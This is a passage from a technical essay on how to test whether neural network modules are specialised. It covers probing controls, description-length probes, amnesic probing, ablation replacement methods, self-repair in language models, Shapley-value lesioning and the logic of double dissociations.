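Others have criticised control tasks on related grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags may make the task rather trivial, whereas in natural language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task made one probe appear the least selective of those compared, while the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explained that random labels do not guarantee that the network's state lacks the information needed to predict them. These criticisms have merit, but they don't justify going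 back to raw accuracy. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival criterion largely agreed on which probes to prefer in three languages, and recommended using some control of this kind to choose probes.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer an alternative that measures how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block at full price, which is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per digit. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to predict the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is

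L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over every later label yᵢ with its hidden state hᵢ. Each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 labels and the first block of 100 takes 332 bits to encode. If a probe on one module gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 from then on, the total is about 1,840 bits. If a probe on another module gives it only 0.5 until half the labels have been encoded, and 0.9 afterwards, the total is about 5,990 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the digit was much easier to find in the first module.

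In Voita and Titov's experiments, this measure was more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was never shorter for it. The measure also separated trained from random networks more clearly. On one layer, the trained network scored 97.8% with a description length of 192 kilobits, and the random network scored 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The measure is also practical, because one can compute it by training an ordinary probe repeatedly on growing portions of the data.

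### Decodable but unused

These controls test whether the information is in the module or only in the probe, but they don't show whether the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode a property that its training task never required. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe could still identify tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on sentences of all tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random representations instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

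One can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the hidden state that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%.

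| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependence | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
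| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows support the objection. Probes identified where phrases begin and end much more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample for a correlation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier than the final layer, which is the one they tested. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries reduced performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so calling this information "unused" is a slight exaggeration.

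The first row has a different problem. Deleting 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden state leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of the three cases. They also tried two more precise methods, which deleted only 12 to 45 directions. Removing grammatical dependence reduced word prediction accuracy to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to use this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*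 (2024) proposes scoring such methods on both how fully they remove the target and how well they preserve everything else.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision network to count objects, then copied the activity at an object's position from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes read the count poorly at such positions. In the final layers, the probes scored above 90% but copying had no effect. Low accuracy in one of the four cells is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the information is absent.

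Even when a network does use a variable, a probe may read it from the wrong place. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed linear probes for continuous quantities. If one splits the hidden state into uncorrelated directions, the weight that the probe gives to each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B by copying one person's activity into another's along the direction a probe had found for birth year. With the unpenalised probe, the error in the decade the model then produced was 13.7, the same as with no copying at all. With a suitable penalty it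 fell to 7.1. In a smaller network, the unpenalised probe predicted unseen data better than the penalised one and its direction still had virtually no effect on the output, so testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar mismatch for a probe that separates true from false statements. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features from both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features from the probe's list alone and 1% for 16 random features. On held-out data, with slightly larger sets, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the contrast is real but less sharp than the title suggests.

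These last two results matter a good deal to anyone who wants to remove a digit from a module by deleting the direction that a probe has found, but they matter less for the specialisation score, which uses only the probe's accuracy.

The two-digit task also limits how far unused information can mislead. The network cannot follow the parity rule reliably without information about both digits. If probes find the first digit in module 0 and no trace of it in module 1, a network that answers correctly is almost certainly using the copy in module 0. If they find it in both modules, one copy may be unused, and probing can't show which. A high probing score is therefore more trustworthy than a low one, provided that an untrained network with the same wiring scores much lower.

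Probing is best suited to testing the first of the four criteria for a module, that it carries only a sub-function, because probing shows which results are available in a module and which are missing. It gives only limited evidence about domain specificity. When each module has its own image, the wiring already determines what the module receives, and when both modules receive both images, a module's state may react strongly to a digit that no probe can decode. Leakage found by probing gives a hint about encapsulation. Probing cannot test separate modifiability, because the experimenter does not impair any part of the network.

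## Ablation: what is lost when a module is removed

Béna and Goodman test separate modifiability by ablation, which means removing a module and seeing what the network can no longer do. The results are easy to misread, because removing a module can disrupt the rest of the network so badly that it fails at tasks the module never performed. The rest of the network can also compensate for a missing module so well that the module looks unimportant.

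### The procedure for two digits

For the two-digit network, ablation starts in the same way as probing, except that the modules share a readout:

1. Train the network on the parity task, then freeze its weights.
2. Train one new readout on the hidden states of both modules together to name each digit.
3. Measure its accuracy for each digit on unseen images.
4. Blank the entire state of module 0 and measure both accuracies again with the same readout.
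5. Restore module 0 and do the same with module 1.

Module 0 counts as specialised on the first digit if blanking it ruins accuracy on that digit but not on the other. The readout must not be retrained after the lesion, because that would turn the test into an ordinary probe of the remaining module. Accuracy on the parity task would be a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on each digit separately, because an ideally modular network that lost either module could at best report the digit it still has. That answer is right roughly half the time, so both lesions would give similar scores.

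Béna and Goodman describe their measure as the loss of performance on a digit when they mask a module's state, and they give its base value as chance accuracy, 0.1. These statements don't quite fit together, because masking a module with no link to a digit would cause a loss of 0. A base value of 0.1 would instead suit the accuracy that a module supports alone while the other is masked. The published description doesn't make clear which quantity is in the table, so anyone who wants to reproduce the four numbers should check the released code.

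For the specialisation score F, the answer makes no difference. If A(m, k) is the accuracy for digit k after masking module m, both readings lead to

F = |A(0, 1) − A(0, 0) + A(1, 0) − A(1, 1)| / 1.8

The individual cells do differ, however, and a low F is hard to interpret without them. A workable definition for each cell is the share of above-chance accuracy that the lesion destroys:

L(m, k) = (A(k) − A(m, k)) / (A(k) − c)

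where A(k) is the accuracy for digit k in the intact network and c is chance. The share is 0 when the lesion does no harm and 1 when it reduces the readout to guessing. Here is an invented example:

| State of the network | Accuracy, digit 0 | Accuracy, digit 1 | Share lost, digit 0 | Share lost, digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | | |
| Module 0 blanked | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
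| Module 1 blanked | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Blanking module 0 lowers the accuracy for digit 0 by 0.77. The intact accuracy is 0.85 above chance, so the readout loses 91% of its advantage over guessing. The four shares give F⁰ = 0.85, F¹ = −0.75 and F = 0.80. The formula with 1.8 gives 0.76 for the same accuracies because it assumes the intact readout is perfect. The share is only meaningful when the intact accuracy is well above chance. Otherwise, a fall from 0.13 to the chance level of 0.10 would count as a total loss.

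The timing of the blanking also matters. If the experimenter blanks module 0 only in the final state that goes to the readout, module 1 has already received module 0's signals, so the test shows only which module the readout used. Blanking module 0 at every time step also cuts off those signals. Any loss on digit 1 may then mean that module 1 depends on module 0, which is closer to the question of whether the modules can be modified separately.

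Ablation that blanks only the final state also has the weakness that the random network revealed in probing, so it needs the same comparison with an untrained network.

### What to put in the module's place

Ablating a module means replacing its activations, and the choice of replacement values can change the result. The usual options are zero, each unit's average over many inputs, and the units' values on another input. Researchers call the last option counterfactual or resample ablation.

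Zero ablation treats an activation of zero as "no signal". Suppose that a unit in module 0 has an activation of about 0.9 whatever the digits are, so it carries no information about them. The readout may have learned a weight of −4 from this unit to the answer "3", along with a constant of 3.6 that cancels its effect. Setting the unit to zero leaves the constant uncancelled, so the score for "3" rises by 3.6 on every input, and the readout may output "3" for nearly all of them. Accuracy would then collapse even though the ablation removed no information about either digit.

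Mean ablation would leave that unit at 0.9 and do no damage. But it assumes that the average state is neutral, which can also be false. If two units have activations of 0.9 and −0.9 for even digits, and −0.9 and 0.9 for odd ones, their averages are 0 and 0, a state that never occurs in the network. Training did not constrain how later units respond to this state, so the damage may come from the state being unusual and not from the loss of information about parity.

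Counterfactual ablation uses only states that the module has had. It replaces information about the current input with information about a donor input, so the donor should be chosen at random. If every donor had a different first digit from the current input, the readout would tend to give the donor's digit and its accuracy would fall below chance, towards 0. An accuracy of 0 would be a "loss" of 112% in the example above. The inserted state can also conflict with the rest of the network, since module 0's state may include signals from module 1 about the donor's second digit, which contradict what module 1 now contains.

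*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of layers in a language model with their output on 15 other prompts, called donors. On average this removed a layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied substantially between donors, so a single donor gives a noisy result.

In language models, too, the measured damage can depend on what replaces the removed component's output. Each component usually adds its output to a running sum. The model divides the final sum by a factor proportional to the sum's size, then uses the result to compute a score for every possible next word. Researchers often ablate attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. If removing a head shrinks the sum, the model divides by a smaller factor, and the remaining outputs have a larger effect on the scores.

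In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this rescaling factor for one head of a small model, on the 2% of words for which the head mattered most. The factor shrank for 91% of these words under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, could raise the correct word's score although the head had been adding to that score. The rescaling was responsible, since no later component could have responded to the loss.

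Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. If an experimenter overwrites a unit's activation with the value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the unit's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, −1 gives it the other statement's value, and 0 removes the difference between true and false.

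Suppose a unit has the value 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which signals "false" twice as strongly as the false statement normally does. It gives the false statement a dose of 2, which doubles its usual signal. Zeroing the unit therefore adds a signal instead of removing one. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but dividing by Δ can still produce a large dose for pairs with nearly equal values.

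For the two-digit network, random donors are the safest default. Mean ablation is also easy to try, and if the two methods give very different results, the size of the loss is weak evidence of what the module does.

### Controls for lesions

Blanking any 25 of the 50 units is likely to do some damage, so the loss from blanking a module needs a baseline, such as the loss from blanking 25 units chosen at random from both modules, repeated many times. About half of each random set will come from each module, so these lesions should reduce performance on both digits roughly equally. If blanking module 0 reduces performance on the first digit no more than blanking a typical random set does, the boundary between the modules has no special importance for that digit.

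Removing the same number of units can disturb a network by different amounts, because some units are more active than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this for the blocks of a vision network by comparing each ablation with control changes that have the same size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. One version of the control also matches the size of the change in each channel. If the ablation does more damage than the control, that is better evidence that the block's computation mattered than the ablation's damage alone.

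Lesion size must also be chosen carefully. Blanking two or three units may have no measurable effect, while a large lesion may reduce accuracy on both digits to chance, hiding any difference between them. Blanking 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 units of a module shows whether accuracy falls more for one digit across a range of lesion sizes or only at one size.

The jobs also need to be equally difficult. In the standard two-digit task they are, because both images come from the same set. If the second image were noisier, a lesion that merely disturbed the whole network would probably hurt the second digit more, which could be mistaken for specialisation. To prevent this, one can add noise to the easier images until the intact network is equally accurate on both digits. Correcting for chance doesn't fix the problem, because two jobs with the same chance level can differ greatly in difficulty.

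Finally, accuracy has to be measured on data that was not used to train the readout, compute the mean activations or choose the units to remove. The choice of units is the easiest of these to overlook. The most damaging of 1,000 random lesions will look unusually harmful on the images used to select it, even if all the lesions are equally harmful on new images.

### Redundancy and repair

Suppose both modules recognise the first digit and the joint readout can use either copy. Blanking one module then does little harm, because the copy in the other remains. The table therefore shows no strong link between the first digit and either module, even though both recognise it.

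The same thing can happen inside a single unit. If a tanh unit receives an input of 2 from each of two sources, its activation is tanh(4), or 0.999. Removing either source alone lowers the activation only to tanh(2), or 0.964, so each source looks almost irrelevant, even though removing both lowers the activation to 0.

In language models, some components change their output after a lesion in a way that offsets the damage, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed an attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model, a later one contributed more and partly made up for the loss. They called this form of self-repair the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing units, so dropout can't explain the result.

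Rushing and Nanda define self-repair, after a head is removed, as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head normally adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When they removed single heads from models in several families, they found repair that was incomplete on average and erratic from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

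*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. After text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, a loss of 11%, which would normally suggest that they hardly matter.

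The margin persists because eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. To confirm that these heads were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their normal outputs. The margin then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

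Their method for finding backups removes each head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model already missing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance of the output. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the ranking succeeded only 40% of the time on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing. The backups thus respond to the loss of particular heads and not just to damage of a certain size.

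It is tempting to think of a backup as a spare part that switches on when the main part fails, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. They varied the dose at one or two key units and measured the contribution of others further along. Within the range of natural activations, most of these contributions followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the key units, and γ is a fixed slope. When γ is negative, the later component opposes the key units' signal in the intact network. Weakening that signal also weakens the opposition, so the output recovers somewhat. The response of a backup component that activated only after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal weakened past some threshold, and then rise.

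Of the 81 components that the key units could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses reasonably well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the name task also fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. The growth Gong and colleagues saw is compatible with this, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their contribution rose gradually as more of the main heads were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single true-or-false task and selected components whose weights linked them to words about truth, so it is too early to conclude that all self-repair works this way.

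Other work suggests that the repair has more than one source. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair on the name task to two heads that normally suppress words the model is about to repeat. With the main heads gone, they have less to suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes this relaxed suppression from increased contributions by the remaining components. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, removing ten heads produced a repair of 0.97, with 0.51 coming from increased contributions. When twenty or more heads were removed, increased contributions supplied at least twice as much as relaxed suppression, so testing a single lesion size would have given a misleading picture of the balance.

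A small drop in performance after a lesion does not show whether module 1 takes over because it also recognises the first digit or merely stops opposing module 0. The distinction matters for modularity because the two modules share a job in the first case, while in the second module 1 need not recognise that digit at all. Measuring the accuracy of module 1 alone, or training a probe on it, can often distinguish the two cases.

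### Lesioning combinations

Removing several components together can help when they are redundant, but it can also mislead, because their effects may cancel. If two components add 3 and −3 to a score, removing both leaves the score unchanged, though removing either one alone would change it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for components that supposedly do not matter on a given input. The output should stay the same under random partial removals of those components, and also when an optimiser chooses the partial removals to do the most damage.

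Béna and Goodman warn that single lesions can be insufficient to establish causes, or even biased, and cite Fakhar and Hilgetag's *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). The remedy is to lesion many combinations of parts and average each part's contribution using the Shapley value from game theory. One starts with every part removed, restores the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much each restoration improves performance. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement from restoring it, taken over all possible orders.

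Take three units, A, B and C. A and B each hold a copy of the first digit, and either copy is enough to give an above-chance accuracy of 0.8. C adds another 0.1 independently, so the intact network reaches 0.9. Removing A alone costs nothing, removing B alone costs nothing, and removing C costs 0.1. Single lesions therefore account for only 0.1 of the 0.9. Restoring the units in all six orders gives a different picture:

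| Order of restoring | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Whichever copy is restored first gets the credit, so each gets half on average. The three values add up to 0.9 because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully lesioned one.

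Because Shapley values are averages, they can be the same for two modules that are copies as for two that are both needed. If the network needed both A and B to gain the 0.8, whichever was restored second would be credited with the whole gain, and each would again have a Shapley value of 0.4. Single lesions would distinguish the two cases, because removing one module would lose the full 0.8 if both were needed and nothing if they were copies. Single-lesion losses are therefore worth reporting next to the Shapley values.

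With three units there are only eight combinations to test, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵, so the practical method is to sample random orders. In the example, A's gain is 0.8 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so an average over 1,000 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.013. For 50 units this takes about 50,000 evaluations of a very small network.

A harder problem to fix is that half of the average comes from networks missing at least half of their units. With zero or mean ablation, many of these networks will be in states far from any that occurred in training. Sampling every combination makes this problem worse instead of averaging it out, so the choice of replacement matters even more here than for single lesions.

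With only two modules, Shapley values take almost no extra work to compute. A module's Shapley value is the average of the accuracy lost by removing it from the intact network and the accuracy above chance that it supports alone. In the earlier example, removing module 0 lowers accuracy on the first digit by 0.77, and module 0 alone supports accuracy 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68 above chance. Its Shapley value is 0.725, or 85% of the intact network's accuracy above chance, and module 1 gets the other 15%. If the two modules held perfect copies of the digit, each would get 50%, whereas single lesions would give both zero.

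## Whether a double dissociation proves separate modules

Suppose blanking module 0 ruins recognition of the first digit but spares the second, and blanking module 1 does the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuropsychologists have long treated it as the best evidence for separate components that brain damage can provide. For most of that time they had no way to check the inference, because nobody has an independent list of the mind's components. Researchers can check it in artificial networks and electronic circuits, and it is less secure than many who relied on it believed.

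### Why one dissociation is not enough

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) illustrates why a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate modules with the example of people who can walk but can hardly run. Both activities depend on the same legs and lungs, but running demands more of them, so moderate damage stops running first. Running and throwing show a double dissociation, because a broken leg prevents running but spares throwing, and a broken arm does the opposite. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, since running would have to be both harder and easier than throwing.

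The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term "double dissociation" in 1955 to address the same problem. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares touch, the temporal lobes may serve only vision, or they may serve both senses, with vision more easily impaired. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, in a different place, that impaired touch and spared vision, which he thought would be conclusive proof. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes how other researchers soon objected that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty.

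Two patients with memory problems illustrate the argument. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information passed through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because HM could have lost only the later stage. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When Tim Shallice heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that such a case was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases suggested a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken digits.

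KF's case alone arguably provided most of the evidence, because his was the one dissociation that the theory ruled out. Chater similarly argues that patients who can read real words but not invented ones already challenge some network models of reading, even though theirs is a single dissociation. How much a dissociation shows depends on which theories it contradicts, and whether it is single or double is only a rough guide to that.

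### Shallice's version of the argument

In a book of 1988, which Davies discusses at length, Shallice called a dissociation like the one between running and walking a resource artefact. Suppose that one system performs two tasks, that damage reduces some resource in the system, and that performance on either task never improves as the resource shrinks. The tasks may still depend on the resource in different ways. In this invented example, task I holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses, while task II declines steadily:

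| Patient | Resource left | Score on task I | Score on task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Patient A is better at task I than at task II, and patient B is better at task II than at task I. Some definitions would count this as a double dissociation, although there is only one system. But patient A also does better than patient B on both tasks, as one would expect of someone with less damage.

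Shallice required a crossover between patients, in which patient A does better than patient B on task I but worse on task II. A single resource cannot produce this pattern, because A would need to have more of the resource left than B to do better on task I, but less than B to do worse on task II.

Inferring separate modules from a crossover requires further assumptions. Davies lists three that neuropsychologists make: that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove or impair components but not add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same components. Without the third assumption, two patients would not count as two lesions of one system. The argument about resources also assumes that a single number can describe how badly damaged a component is.

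Even with all this in place, Shallice did not think that separate modules followed. Two modules that both contribute to both tasks can produce a crossover if task I relies more on one and task II more on the other. He also described two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees perfectly at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but the visual field is a continuous map, and it makes little sense to posit a module for each position on it. Separate systems can also share some stages. Bergeron gives the example of face and object recognition, which dissociate even though both use the same early stages of vision.

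### A reading network with no module for either kind of word

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network in which two pathways both serve two tasks. The network reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Its 32 letter units feed 10 hidden units, which feed 98 units for features of meaning. These meaning units then drive 61 units for speech sounds. They also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which pull an approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word.

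The network learned 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract ones, such as "tact". Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words more features of meaning, on the theory that concrete concepts are richer. They then removed random connections from different places in the trained network and averaged the results:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
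|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to hidden units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

This passes Shallice's test, because concrete words do better after the first lesion and abstract words do better after the second. Real patients show the same crossover. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) cites PW, who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

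The network has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, though one would naturally infer them from the percentages alone. Every word uses both pathways. The direct pathway from the letters produces a rough version of the meaning, which the clean-up units refine. Concrete words have many features, so they engage the clean-up units strongly, and these can correct a poor rough version. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on the direct pathway.

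David Plaut later presented this network as a double dissociation without modularity. Bullinaria replies that the two pathways clearly contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and that the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. He has a point, because the pathways do have separate jobs, with one forming a first approximation and the other refining it. The lesions correctly reveal a division of labour, but they wrongly suggest that one pathway reads concrete words and the other reads abstract words, because those were the only tasks tested.

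The size of the effect gives more warning than its presence. The intact network read every word correctly, so the first lesion destroyed 47.3% of performance on concrete words and 74.6% on abstract words, and the second destroyed 71.6% and 57.3%. Putting these losses into the specialisation score gives

F = |(0.473 − 0.746) − (0.716 − 0.573)| / 2 = 0.21

which is a long way from the 1 of two complete specialists. The crossover also depends on comparing a mild lesion of one pathway with a severe lesion of the other. When Plaut and Shallice removed 70% of the connections from letters to hidden units, the network read only 7.4% of concrete words and 1.5% of abstract ones. Set against the 70% lesion of the clean-up pathway, this is worse on both kinds of word, so the crossover disappears and F falls to 0.10.

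### Chosen pairs and whole populations

Neuropsychologists usually argue from individual patients, and the patients who become well known are those with the clearest dissociations. In a neural network, an experimenter can make thousands of lesions and measure how often they produce dissociations that clear.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, produced double dissociations in a simpler reading network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random, treating each copy as a patient. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt performance on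 concrete words more.

Malharin and colleagues regard the mixed result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But they counted a patient as having a deficit whenever one kind of word was further from its correct meaning than the other, with no minimum difference. Among 100 patients whose differences scatter around zero, some will count as having each deficit. The lopsided result for the meaning units is better evidence of specialisation, though it may partly reflect the measure, since concrete words have more features to get wrong.

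Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve. Plunkett and Bandelow tested the idea on a larger scale in a 2006 study, which Davies analyses. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then lesioned 13,720 copies by removing a random 1% of the connections from each. They counted a skill as intact if it kept at least 95% of its original performance and as impaired if it kept no more than half. By this standard, regular past tenses were intact and irregular ones impaired in 126 copies, and one copy showed the reverse.

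So a network with a single route can show a double dissociation, but it does so very rarely. There are about 94 million ways to choose two of the 13,720 copies, and only 126 of those pairs combine the two opposite deficits, or about 1.3 in a million. Davies uses this figure to treat a double dissociation as evidence to be weighed. If D is the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

P(two routes | D) / P(one route | D) = [P(D | two routes) / P(D | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

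The last ratio compares how plausible the two theories were beforehand, and the ratio in the first square brackets is how far the evidence should shift that judgement. If, for illustration, random damage to a network with two routes produced a double dissociation in one pair out of 1,000, the evidence would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 770. Davies suggests measuring the actual rate by lesioning a network with one route trained only on regular verbs and another trained only on irregular ones.

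A double dissociation is strong evidence in this calculation because the pair was chosen at random. Someone who searches all 13,720 copies for the best pair will find a double dissociation in the network with one route, and presumably also in the one with two. The probability of finding one is then close to 1 under either theory, so finding one is almost no evidence for either.

Reporting every lesion avoids this problem and also shows how often each deficit occurs. Plunkett and Bandelow observe that separate routes should produce the two opposite deficits in more equal numbers, but in their network one was 126 times as common as the other. That imbalance is stronger evidence for a single route than one unusual lesioned copy of the network is for two routes.

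Bullinaria argues that many double dissociations in networks occur only because the networks are small. An output unit adds up many positive and negative signals, which partly cancel. In his network with 30 hidden units, a single connection often contributed more than the entire sum, so losing it could shift the output in either direction. With 100 hidden units, very few connections had that much influence. He finds that as such networks grow, the double dissociations give way to single ones, in which damage impairs exceptions more than items that follow a regular pattern. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

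Size does not remove every counterexample, however. Bullinaria also reports a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items in a fully distributed network. Being common and being regular both protect an item, but these protections weaken at different rates as damage increases. How fast each kind of item declines depends on the type of damage, but Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found in a survey of such models that researchers have often assumed that removing units, removing connections and adding noise have equivalent effects.

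The two-digit network, with 25 units per module, is small by Bullinaria's standard. Blanking a whole module gives only one result per module in each trained network, so averaging out such accidents requires training many networks.

### Circuits whose parts do not match the tasks

The critics objected that the reading network had no modules of the expected kind. Chater and Ganis show that the inference can also go wrong in a clearly modular system. Their example is a flip-flop, a memory circuit made of seven logic gates that stores a single bit. A control signal switches it between two tasks. In repetition, it copies a stream of a's and b's as they arrive, and in rehearsal, it holds one letter and ignores the rest.

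Chater and Ganis cut each wire and broke each gate in the circuit in several ways, and 30 of these lesions had some effect. Five abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. One group of gates lets the input in and another stores the latest letter, and both tasks use both groups. The double dissociation counts against this description, even though it is the closest to the truth. The obvious explanation of the lesion results is instead a box for repetition, a box for rehearsal, and a shared box that chooses between them.

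The double dissociation arises because a gate can break in more than one way. If an input gate stops responding to the control signal and always lets its input through, repetition still works, but rehearsal fails because new letters keep getting in. If the same gate is stuck at "off", both tasks fail. All five lesions that spared rehearsal left the output locked on b after the first b in the stream. This ruins repetition but does little harm to rehearsal, which consists of holding an output fixed. Shallice's argument about resources does not apply, because these differences can't be reduced to a single amount of damage.

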